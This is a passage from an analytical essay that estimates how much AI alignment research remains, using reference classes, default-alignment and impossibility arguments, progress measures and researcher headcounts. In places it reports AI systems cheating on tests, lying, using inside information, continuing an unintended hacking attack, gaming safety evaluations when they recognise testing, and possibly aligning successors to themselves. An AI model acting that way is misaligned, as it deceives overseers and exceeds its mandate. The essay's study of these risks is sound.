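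Davidson's figures for general AI give a much lower value. His central estimate is a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year of work, for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. At that rate, total effort doubles in about 16 years, and Davidson puts the chance of success per doubling at about 6%.

| Basis for α | α | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Chance of success by 50,000, if unsolved at 5,000 |
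|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 0.5 | 29% | 68% |
| Chosen to match the running example | 0.18 | 11% | 33% |
| Davidson's central estimate for general AI | 0.09 | 6% | 19% |

The last column runs from 19% to 90%, so these sources don't narrow the estimate much. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses a baseline of a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources, almost exactly the running example's figure, but this is an assumption and not a measurement. The post argues that few solvable problems are ten times harder than this, since such a problem would need a thousand times the resources for a 10% chance of being solved.

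Readers of the post tested the idea with the example of a school pupil who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. One reader thought the chance of success in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, because the pupil might find a trick. Another thought it could well be lower if the pupil had tried every tool they knew and couldn't learn new ones. This second reader then kept changing their mind about whether real research is like that.

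### How far to trust the reference classes

The conjecture data show how hard it is to learn a distribution from past problems. The first data came from a *New Scientist* article that looked at how long 18 solved problems had taken and gave a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) by 2024. The article left out unsolved problems, which makes mathematics look faster than it is. Hisano and Sornette included them, but suspect that their own list makes mathematics look too slow, because a conjecture solved within a few years seldom becomes famous enough to be listed. They also found that lognormal and other curves fitted about as well as a constant yearly chance of solution, so we can't determine which shape to use from even the best data available.

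Their own forecast gave a 41% chance that P versus NP, which is still open, would be solved by 2024. At 1% a year, the chance of a solution in the 12 years left when they wrote was only 11%. The same rate gives 41% over the full 53 years from 1971, when the problem was first stated, to 2024, but 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. They mention that they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, so they may have reached 41% in some other way.

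A deeper difficulty in converting years to researcher-years is that the effort on each conjecture may not have grown along with mathematics as a whole, as an α of 0.5 assumes. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew at about the same rate as world population. If mathematicians spread out over the growing number of conjectures, each one may have received about the same attention every year. In that case, a constant chance per year means a constant chance per researcher-year, and the distribution of effort has a thin tail instead of a heavy one. The 100-year average is consistent with both possibilities. AI systems have also begun to settle open problems much faster than people did, so the old rate may no longer hold even in mathematics.

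Davidson considers conjectures the least informative of his four reference classes, although they have the best data. He gives the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. The 11 successes he lists took a median of 75 years. A list of successes can't show how often such fields fail, so his cautious estimate is a 25% chance of success within 100 years of effort. His optimistic estimate is 50% within 50 years.

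Engineering history has the same gap, since the steam-engine safety and rocketry estimates used to illustrate the running example's range both describe efforts that worked. For research grants we could in principle count the failures too, because funders know what each project cost and what it promised. But applicants pick questions they expect to answer with the money available, so the completion rate would mostly measure how well they pick. That makes it a poor guide to alignment, which nobody chose because it looked easy.

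Alignment research may also differ in kind from all these reference classes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that alignment leaves no room for trial and error. If that is right, past projects indicate how long it takes to find something that works after many attempts, whereas alignment has to work on the first attempt that matters. This is a reason to shift the whole distribution towards higher values, but it doesn't determine how far.

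### Whole fields and single problems

So far, each doubling of effort has had equal value because we don't know where a single threshold lies. Cotton-Barratt argues in a companion post that a field with many separate problems tends to show the same pattern even in hindsight. Suppose the problems vary in difficulty over several factors of ten, with similar numbers at each level, and that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable. Solving all the problems at one level then takes about ten times as much effort as solving all those at the level below, but yields roughly the same total benefit. Benefits therefore grow with the logarithm of effort.

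The result doesn't depend much on the order in which people work on problems. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, people work simultaneously on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. An extra unit of effort is a quarter as useful after 1,000 units as after 200, close to the fifth that logarithmic returns would give. Returns are not roughly logarithmic near the beginning and end of a field, or when one discovery is worth far more than the rest.

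Cotton-Barratt's evidence in *Part 4* of the same series (2015) includes drug approvals and historical research progress. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the US per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Logarithmic returns would produce this decline if total past spending had grown about a hundredfold. Since 2010 this rate has risen slightly, partly because companies have turned to rarer diseases, so each new drug now helps fewer patients.

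Whether this applies to alignment depends on how risk falls as research continues. If many modest results each remove some of the danger, alignment is like a field, and its record so far is evidence about what comes next. If nearly all the benefit depends on one central problem, Cotton-Barratt advises using the single-problem model, under which a long list of solved subproblems is only weak evidence about *D*.

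### What failure so far tells us

Cutting off the prior at 5,000 researcher-years uses only the fact that the field hasn't finished. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) considers what else a failure might mean. In his model, a researcher can spend resources to think up new approaches, each of which may be valid or flawed. Only work on a valid approach can succeed, at a rate that depends on whether the problem is easy or hard. When nothing has worked yet, the researcher can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

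When the problem's difficulty is unknown, the best plan involves returning to earlier approaches, whereas if it were known, the best plan would be to give each approach a fixed amount of effort and then drop it for good. In one of Wu's examples, the researcher works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then splits effort between both until 2.25 before starting a third. The researcher returns to the first approach because the second one's failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, which would also explain why the first hadn't worked yet.

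Continued failure doesn't steadily raise the estimated difficulty either. In that example, the problem has an even chance of being hard, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast on an easy problem. One unit of failed work on a single approach raises the chance that the problem is hard from 50% to 60%. After five units it is back to about 50%, because by then the approach is almost certainly flawed, and a flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard. If the researcher had instead spent one unit on each of five approaches and all had failed, the chance that the problem is hard would be 88%.

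In both cases the researcher has done five units of work without success, and the simple cut-off treats them the same. A Pareto distribution goes further, because the expected remaining work grows in proportion to the work that has failed. That seems too pessimistic if alignment researchers have spent most of their time on one dead end, since they would have about as much left to do as when they started. It is more reasonable if they have given many different ideas a fair try. Wu's model is much tidier than real research, since it assumes that approaches look equally promising at first and that everyone recognises a success. Still, two forecasters who agree that the field has done 5,000 researcher-years of work could reasonably draw different conclusions from its failure if they disagree about how many distinct approaches it has tried.

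## Allowing for alignment that needs no work or cannot be achieved

All four curves in the last section assume that alignment takes more than 5,000 researcher-years and that some finite amount of work would solve it. Whatever their parameters, they leave out the point masses for alignment by default and for alignment that no research can achieve.

Call the probability of alignment by default *p*₀ and the probability that alignment can't be achieved *p*∞. The rest, 1 − *p*₀ − *p*∞, is the probability that alignment takes a finite amount of dedicated work, and the smooth curve describes only that case. The chance of finishing with cumulative effort *N* is then

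P = *p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀ − *p*∞) × *F*(*N*)

where *F*(*N*) is now the chance of success by *N* if *D* is finite and not trivial.

If *p*₀ is 15% and *p*∞ is 10%, both made up for illustration, the smooth part has the remaining 75% of the probability. In the running example, cumulative effort reaches about 42,500 researcher-years after roughly ten years, and the log-uniform curve gives a 31% chance that this is enough. The smooth part therefore contributes 31% of 75%, or 23%, and adding the 15% from *p*₀ gives 38%.

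Whatever the timeline, the answer can't fall below *p*₀ or rise above 1 − *p*∞. If transformative AI arrived tomorrow, *F* would be close to zero and the answer would be about 15%. If it took a thousand years, *F* could reach 100% and the answer would be 90%. Between these limits, each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points instead of 10. With these numbers, the two point masses together raise the answer if *F* is below 60% and lower it if *F* is above that. The estimate of *p*₀ therefore matters most to someone who expects AI soon, while the estimate of *p*∞ matters more to someone who expects a long wait.

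### From trivial to impossible

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a chart of how hard alignment might be, with five labels: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. Its curves show how different groups spread their beliefs over that range. The two ends correspond roughly to *p*₀ and *p*∞, and the three middle labels to the smooth part. *How hard a problem is alignment* describes the "Anthropic" curve as highest between the steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak around "impossible". None of the four curves in the last section has a second peak, but adding a point mass would produce one.

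The researcher-years required don't rise steadily across the middle labels. The same post uses a language model's estimate that mathematicians have spent about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, and guesses, "very arbitrarily", that solving it might take 6,000 to 60,000 in total. That is close to the range for steam-engine safety and far below Apollo. P versus NP is further along the chart because it may need a new way of thinking that more money and people can't quickly produce. If alignment is like that, the research could take decades even if *D* is modest.

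### Estimates of alignment by default

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, puts the chance that AI ends up aligned by default at about 10%. First, an AI that learns to make predictions has to form a simple internal representation of human values, as neural networks already do for things like trees. He gives this 70%. Then, when developers train the AI on human feedback, it has to adopt that representation as its target instead of learning to produce whatever gets good feedback. He gives this only 10–20%, because the feedback has to be good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the AI to work out exactly how people produced it. Together, the two steps give 7–14%. He roughly halves his 10% for the long term, when the first aligned AI would have to align its successors.

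Other people have since given higher numbers. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* starts from Wentworth's 10%, which it broadly accepts, and raises it to around 30% because of progress in language models. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, gives a 70% chance of no catastrophic misalignment by default. If alignment by default fails, he gives a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods work, so his overall chance of alignment is 91%.

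The alignment researcher Max Harms disputes this in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2025), arguing that people who split a question into stages often don't update enough after each one. The mixture formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone set *p*₀ to 70% and *p*∞ to 10%. If alignment by default failed, a third of the remaining 30% would be the probability that alignment is impossible. Further research could then have at most a 67% chance of success, even with unlimited time.

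These estimates also describe different events. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate includes the alignment training that companies would do anyway, much of which came out of alignment research. Another forecaster, who put the total risk of catastrophe at about 50%, assigned 10% to worlds where common-sense safety efforts are enough and 40% to worlds where success takes a lot of hard technical work. The forecaster thought the arrival date probably mattered little in the first group, which is consistent with treating that group as a floor that doesn't depend on timing.

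A newer estimate is even more optimistic. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. That doesn't mean his *p*₀ is above 90%, because people might survive a misaligned AI and his estimate takes existing research for granted. But if the question is how much work remains, it makes sense for *p*₀ to include worlds where today's methods are enough, since they need no further research either.

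The case for giving a high probability to alignment needing no work rests on how current models behave. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that "the tools we have now will probably suffice". He cites an experiment in which a language model working as a trader used inside information under pressure from its managers. Instructions that strongly discouraged this cut the rate of misbehaviour to nearly zero, while encouraging it raised the rate to nearly 100%. He concludes that the model was trying to do what it thought its managers wanted. In another experiment, training a model against a lie detector cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

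More recent evidence is mixed. Großmann cites a 2026 investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Some of the AI agents recognised that the attack went beyond what people had intended, but carried on because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that alignment isn't improving fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes. This evidence seems to support a higher *p*₀ than Wentworth's, though I wouldn't set it anywhere near 70% based on models that people can still supervise.

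### An easy problem can still go wrong

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) considers a world where developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, places that world at the trivial or steam-engine end of Olah's chart. He expects people to succeed in that world, although he thinks they could still fail.

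One critic thinks this is too confident, even if alignment is only as hard as the steam engine. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Unlike a pump, the vehicle needed brakes, but it had none, and Cugnot allegedly drove it into a wall. The critic asks us to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing only about pumps, and dying if the first version has any flaw. A developer could align one AI and then find that the same methods fail on a more powerful one. A little tinkering might fix the problem, but the AI might not leave time for it. Developers in a race might also skip alignment work they know how to do.

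The first kind of failure is a reason to reserve *p*₀ for worlds that need no further work. Suppose half of the 15% belongs to worlds that need a small amount of work. The estimate if transformative AI arrives in ten years stays at 38%, provided the field does that work in time, but the estimate if it arrives tomorrow falls from 15% to 7.5%. The formula doesn't cover the second kind of failure, because it gives the chance that researchers finish, not the chance that developers use the results. The critic's rough guess is a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

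### Whether mathematics shows that alignment is impossible

Few people have estimated *p*∞. One blogger gives only a 20% chance that aligning superintelligence is a tractable problem, and suspects that no group could permanently control a much smarter one, even in principle. *How hard a problem is alignment* answers this suspicion with its author's own experience. He understands how evolution uses hormones such as oxytocin to make people care about their families, and thinks he could perhaps have resisted, but is happy not to. So a simple motive can work on someone who fully understands it, though one person's experience is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

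Extreme pessimism doesn't require a high *p*∞. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky didn't claim that any of the difficulties he listed was impossible for human science to solve, given enough time and retries. His pessimism is about what people can do before the deadline, so it belongs in the tail of the smooth curve.

The mathematical argument for impossibility usually starts with Rice's theorem (1953), which rules out any algorithm that can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain why in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Suppose a checker could tell whether any AI is aligned. A programmer could then build an AI that runs the checker on its own code and behaves badly if it passes and well if it fails. The checker would be wrong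 either way, so it can't exist.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle we could test every input, but an input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values, which soon becomes too many to test. Großmann collects results showing that verification is hard for neural networks too. Checking even simple properties of one common type is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Other researchers have constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

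Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to AI systems that rewrite themselves. Even if people certify the current version, no algorithm can tell in general whether the next version will still be safe. A supervisor AI doesn't help, because one able to audit a general AI would need certifying too. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that these impossibility results also hold if we accept a small error rate.

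Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but argue that a provably aligned AI is still possible, because the theorem is about arbitrary programs and developers can choose which program to build. They could start from components with proven behaviour and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could also add a judge that checks each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The judge works for any AI guaranteed to stop and produce an output. But writing the judge is a large part of the original problem, and an AI that often gives the default answer won't be very useful.

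Gumbau Mezquita replies that a certificate for one finite system doesn't cover whatever the system turns itself into next. This is a strong objection to letting an AI rewrite itself unchecked, but developers could forbid that and accept a less capable system.

Großmann agrees that the results he collects are about the worst case and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. He still thinks the worst case is the right standard for anyone who wants a general guarantee. Most engineering doesn't meet that standard. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will crash, yet engineers write flight-control software that people trust with their lives. An AI may be aligned even if no one can prove it, and Gumbau Mezquita's argument explicitly allows for systems that are safe but can't be proved safe.

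The theorems are therefore mainly relevant to *q*, the probability that the field is right when it agrees that it has finished. They justify a *p*∞ near 100% if alignment is defined to require a general procedure that certifies any AI and all its future versions, but they are only a weak reason to raise *p*∞ under a definition like Carlsmith's.

### What continued failure tells us

A long run of failed research is also evidence that alignment can't be achieved. Suppose a forecaster starts with a *p*∞ of 10%, puts the other 90% on the log-uniform curve and leaves out *p*₀ for now. The field then reaches 42,500 researcher-years without a solution. If alignment is achievable, this much failure had a 69% chance of happening. If it isn't, failure was certain. By Bayes' rule, the new *p*∞ is

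0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.69) = 14%

The increase is small because the forecaster expected the field not to have succeeded by then even if alignment was achievable. For the same evidence to raise the probability from 10% to 90%, the forecaster would have had to believe that 42,500 researcher-years gave about a 99% chance of success if alignment was achievable.

The longer research goes without a solution, the more *p*∞ depends on the tail of the curve. The log-uniform curve gives no probability to a solution that takes more than 5 million researcher-years, so *p*∞ reaches 100% if research has failed by then. With the Pareto distribution from the last section, it would be only about 27%, because a very hard but solvable problem would still be a good explanation for the failure.

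The same failure is only weak evidence about *p*₀. Even if ordinary development is going to produce aligned superintelligence, researchers today would still be working on unsolved problems, because they couldn't confirm that it had worked until much more powerful systems existed. Wentworth thinks we couldn't be sure even then. *How hard a problem is alignment* rejects the "trivial" label because 25 years of work haven't solved alignment. That is a good argument that alignment isn't a small problem with a solution everyone would recognise, but a much weaker argument against alignment by default.

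If we put the 15% for *p*₀ back in, the same failure raises *p*∞ from 10% to 13% and *p*₀ from 15% to about 20%. Both rise by the same factor because failure removes probability only from the cases where alignment is achievable but needs work. The higher *p*₀ doesn't mean that AI systems have become easier to align, and the chance that alignment is achievable still falls from 90% to 87%.

Evidence about *p*₀ has to come from AI systems themselves, and so far it covers some dangers much better than others. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophic misalignment at 5–10% from training models to predict text, 10–15% from later training that accidentally favours a bad character, and 20–25% from extensive training on long tasks that reward gaining resources and influence. By late 2025 he had cut the first estimate to 1–5%, because much larger models had still not developed goals of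 their own from prediction alone. Models had shown bad characters, but these were mostly easy to catch because the models wrote out their reasoning. He still worried most about training on long tasks, and the good behaviour of existing models did not reassure him because developers had done too little of that training.

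## Estimating how much of the work is done

If alignment takes a finite amount of dedicated work, we can ask what fraction of it the field has already done. A reliable answer would also give us *D*, the total work required. If the 5,000 researcher-years so far are a tenth of the total, *D* is 50,000 researcher-years. People estimate the fraction by dividing the effort spent by the effort required, counting solved subproblems, testing current models, or asking experts. These methods can give very different answers for the same field at the same time.

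### One belief, three fractions

The fraction of the work done is *N*/*D*, the effort spent divided by the effort required. This is the right quantity for the calculation, but nobody knows *D*. Someone with a probability distribution for *D* also has to choose how to turn it into a single fraction.

In the running example, *N* is 5,000 and *D* is log-uniform from 5,000 to 5 million. We could average *N*/*D* over the distribution of *D*, which gives (1 − 1/1,000) / ln 1,000, or 14%. We could instead divide *N* by the median of *D*. The median of a log-uniform distribution is the square root of the product of its lowest and highest values, here about 158,000, so the fraction is 3%. Or we could divide *N* by the mean of *D*, which is (5,000,000 − 5,000) / ln 1,000, or about 723,000. That gives 0.7%.

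| Measure | Fraction done | Total effort this implies | Chance that this total is enough | Fraction if the range for *D* goes up to 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of *N*/*D* | 14% | 35,000 | 28% | 11% |
| *N* over median *D* | 3% | 158,000 | 50% | 1% |
| *N* over average *D* | 0.7% | 723,000 | 72% | 0.09% |

All three fractions come from the same belief about *D*. The average of *N*/*D* is high because alignment might be easy, and half of the 14% comes from the one-in-ten chance that *D* is below 10,000. Hard cases raise the average *D*, half of which comes from the one-in-ten chance that *D* is above 2.5 million. If you have to quote one number, the median is the easiest to interpret, since the field is equally likely to be more or less than 3% done. You don't need any of the three to calculate the chance of finishing in time, because that calculation uses the whole distribution.

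With a Pareto prior, the average *D* is infinite when α is 1 or less, which includes every value in the earlier table, from Davidson's 0.09 to Laplace's 1. Each doubling covers values of *D* twice as large as the one before, while the probability falls by a factor of 2^α. If α is below 1, each doubling therefore adds more to the average than the one before, and if α is exactly 1, each adds the same amount. There are infinitely many doublings, so the sum grows without limit. A forecaster can get a finite average by choosing a maximum *D*, but then the answer depends mostly on that maximum.

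A Pareto prior also makes *N*/*D* useless for tracking progress. As long as the problem is unsolved, the average of *N*/*D* is α/(1 + α), whatever *N* is. With an α of 0.18, the average is 15% after 5,000 researcher-years and still 15% after 5 million, because the likely total rises in proportion to the work done without a solution. The log-uniform prior is only a little better, since ten times as much work without a solution would raise its average from 14% to 21%.

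### Counting solved subproblems

Another approach is to list the parts of the problem and count how many are solved. This doesn't require a guess at *D*, but it treats all the parts as equally large. Suppose alignment has four parts that need 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 researcher-years. A field that has solved the three smallest has solved 75% of the parts and done 10% of the work.

Cotton-Barratt warned about this case, in which nearly all the difficulty is in one part. The count is also likely to overstate progress, because people tend to solve the easy parts first.

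In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger lists reasons alignment might be difficult and asks whether researchers have solved each one, learned that it isn't a problem, or not encountered it yet. He thinks they haven't really encountered the problem of overseeing systems smarter than people, because people can still read and understand what current models do. He also gives three reasons why models might learn bad goals, and thinks only one of them, the danger from training on text prediction, has mostly turned out not to be a problem.

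Taking the midpoints of Hubinger's estimates from early 2024, that danger made up 18% of his total worry, less than the 33% suggested by counting it as one reason out of three. Because he hasn't cut it to zero, the good news removed only about 11% of the total. That figure measures the reduction in danger rather than the share of the work done.

Other researchers think the field has hardly started on the part that matters. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues that every approach meets the same obstacle and that most technical safety work makes no progress on it. As its title suggests, the post locates the obstacle in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. The post says many people share the feeling that most work misses the hard part but agree less about what that part is.

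In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares instead argues that aiming a general AI at anything at all is harder than deciding where to aim it. He doesn't think alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, but he is pessimistic because he thinks almost nobody is working on the most central challenges. If he is right, the fraction done could be tiny even if *D* is moderate, because most of the effort in *N* went elsewhere. For example, if only 250 of the 5,000 researcher-years went into a central problem that needs 20,000, the field has done about 1% of that problem.

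### Work that loses its value

Solutions to subproblems can also stop working as AI becomes more capable. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a point where an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. He thinks this would probably break many of the alignment properties the system had.

Ordinary changes in method can have a milder effect. Leike recalls in *Alignment is not solved* that when he first explained his optimism in 2022, it was much less clear how the technology would develop. Reinforcement learning has since become a much bigger part of training, and the early models trained heavily with it showed worrying behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, tended to cheat on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Researchers had to show that they could align models trained this way, regardless of what they had achieved with earlier ones.

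Garriga-Alonso thinks older theories of AI as a ruthless optimiser made predictions that have failed. If so, some of the research based on those theories may be of little use now, though it still counts towards *N*.

*N*/*D* barely reflects this kind of loss. Suppose alignment would have needed 50,000 researcher-years, the field has done 5,000, and a change of method makes 3,000 of those worthless. The useful work is now 2,000 out of 50,000, or 4%. But *D* counts all work from the start of the field, including the wasted part, so it rises to 53,000, and *N*/*D* falls only from 10% to 9.4%. The chance of finishing in time depends on the work still to do, which rises from 45,000 to 48,000 researcher-years.

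### Scores on measured behaviour

Tests of AI behaviour seem more objective. In 2022, the group that compared a guessed solution date with a forecast of general AI planned a weekly tracker of progress towards safe AI, but found few good tests to base it on. There are many more now, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses them to calculate a number that looks much like a fraction solved.

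"Safety headroom closed" is the share of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score that a new training method removes. If a model starts at 60% on a test for deception and a method raises it to 90%, the method has closed 75% of the headroom. In one study that used this measure, AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed methods and tested each one by training a model for about half an hour. They worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's rules. The best methods greatly reduced the failures, and also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

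Closing 75% of the headroom on deception is real progress, but the figure is relative to a perfect score on a particular test, and a model with a perfect score could still deceive people in situations the test doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public tests already existed for them. They contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing AI whose work people can't judge unaided. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the work, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". An average over the available tests therefore leaves out much of what Hubinger considers the hard part.

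Safety scores can also rise without any alignment research. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of models, many safety scores closely followed both general ability and the amount of computing power used in training. Some of this improvement may be genuine, since a more capable model may better understand what people want. That improvement would be evidence for alignment by default, so a forecaster who also credits it to alignment researchers would be counting it twice.

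The biggest problem is that a test can stop measuring what it used to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report their results on alignment tests, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests. Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at recognising when people are testing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could score 100% even if most alignment research remained to be done.

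### What experts think

Experts can account for what the tests leave out, but they rarely give a number for the fraction done. *How hard a problem is alignment* gives the clearest recent estimate, 10% of the total effort, or 10,000 of 100,000 researcher-years.

Even with that definition, 10% could mean several things to someone who is unsure about *D*. Suppose they have a Pareto prior over *D*. If 10% is the average of *N*/*D*, doubling the total effort has a 7% chance of solving alignment. If 10% is *N* divided by the median *D*, the chance is 19%. For someone certain that *D* is 100,000, the chance is zero.

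Most other percentages from experts measure something other than how much of the work is done. Dalrymple's 5–8% is a chance of human extinction, and the Metaculus forecast of about 20% is the share of experts who will consider the methods of 2029 good enough. Leike gives no percentage in *Alignment is not solved*, but writes that alignment increasingly looks solvable. That kind of optimism can raise the estimated fraction done without anyone doing more work. If you used to think *D* was 500,000 and now think it is 50,000, the same 5,000 researcher-years go from 1% of the job to 10%.

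In a late 2025 comment on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Garriga-Alonso wrote that alignment was on track, partly because people at Anthropic were doing a great job, and that everyone else should work on something different. Hubinger replied that he thinks current models are quite well aligned and the current level of investment is working, but that he expects the problem to get substantially harder.

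Garriga-Alonso compares his argument to mathematical induction. He argues that developers already have a well-aligned model, Claude 3 Opus, and that each aligned model can help them align the next, which will be only slightly smarter. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which people answered difficult questions better with the help of an AI model. A commenter who had worked on a follow-up thought the model probably helped because it and the people were good at different things. In one task, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The model could read the whole story but was worse at understanding it. People may have much less to add once AI is better than they are at nearly everything.

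Hubinger answered that AI abilities are growing exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next widens. He was most worried that a misaligned model would help design its successor and align it to itself instead of to people. Another commenter objected that whether growth is exponential depends on the unit of measurement. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially, but scores that work like chess ratings have risen linearly. Hubinger also said that Anthropic still relied heavily on people checking for alignment problems directly, and Garriga-Alonso accepted this as a reason to be less confident.

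Their disagreement greatly affects the estimate of how much of the work is done. Suppose it takes ten generations of models to reach superintelligence and developers have aligned five of them. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the job is 50% done. If each takes twice as much work as the one before, it is 3% done. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how two people can agree about every model so far and still disagree widely about how much work is left.

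### Low risk from limited models

Risk can be low today because models have limited capabilities, even if much alignment work remains. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's view of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

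A made-up example shows why the reason for the low risk matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The risk is 20% × 1% × 50%, or 1 in 1,000. That meets McAleese's standard for a solution, although the chance of misalignment is still 20%. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned but has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 5%. To bring it back to 1 in 1,000 with the same safeguards, researchers would have to cut the chance of misalignment from 20% to 0.4%.

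So the low risk in 2026 is compatible with almost any fraction of the work being done. The risk can also rise while alignment research makes progress. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, though not negligible. A year later, Anthropic described the risk from its newer models as "low". This is only weak evidence that the risk has grown, because the two risk reports don't cover exactly the same dangers.

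AI capabilities may not stay limited for long either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, safety will have to come mainly from alignment methods instead of limited capabilities, and developers may have little time to find out whether those methods are good enough.

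## Projecting human research effort

We can't measure what share of alignment research is finished, but we can count the people doing it. To project the cumulative effort *N*(*T*) by any arrival date *T*, we need the effort so far, the current rate of work and its growth rate. All three depend on whom we count as alignment researchers, but the answer depends more on the growth rate than on the headcount.

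### Whom to count

The most detailed count of people working on AI safety is McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which updates his 2022 count. He used an AI search tool to find organisations, then looked at their websites to estimate their full-time-equivalent staff. His totals for September 2025 were 620 in technical AI safety and 489 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022.

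*N* should leave out the 489 because their work isn't part of the research that *D* measures, though it might delay transformative AI or persuade companies to use safer methods. Some of the 620 may not belong in *N* either. Of these, 126 are in groups that McAleese classes under evaluations, AI security or forecasting, and testing whether a model is dangerous isn't obviously the same job as making it safe.

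The count also leaves some people out. One critic, who works on technical safety at a university, objected that McAleese had in effect counted only people at AI safety organisations, when many academics and people at Chinese research institutes work on the same problems without using the label. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who splits the week between new alignment methods and ordinary benchmarks. That researcher should count as a fraction of a person, but isn't counted at all. In 2022, three ways of counting technical researchers gave averages of 196, 267 and 580, and the highest came from the method that tried to include academic work.

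Headcounts can overstate research effort at broad institutes. McAleese's governance list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

Company staff are the hardest to count. McAleese counts 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a rough estimate for the same three companies and xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. Half a year of hiring is unlikely to explain OpenAI's jump from 15 to 200, so the two counts must use different definitions. Mentat complains that Olson's definition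 is unclear.

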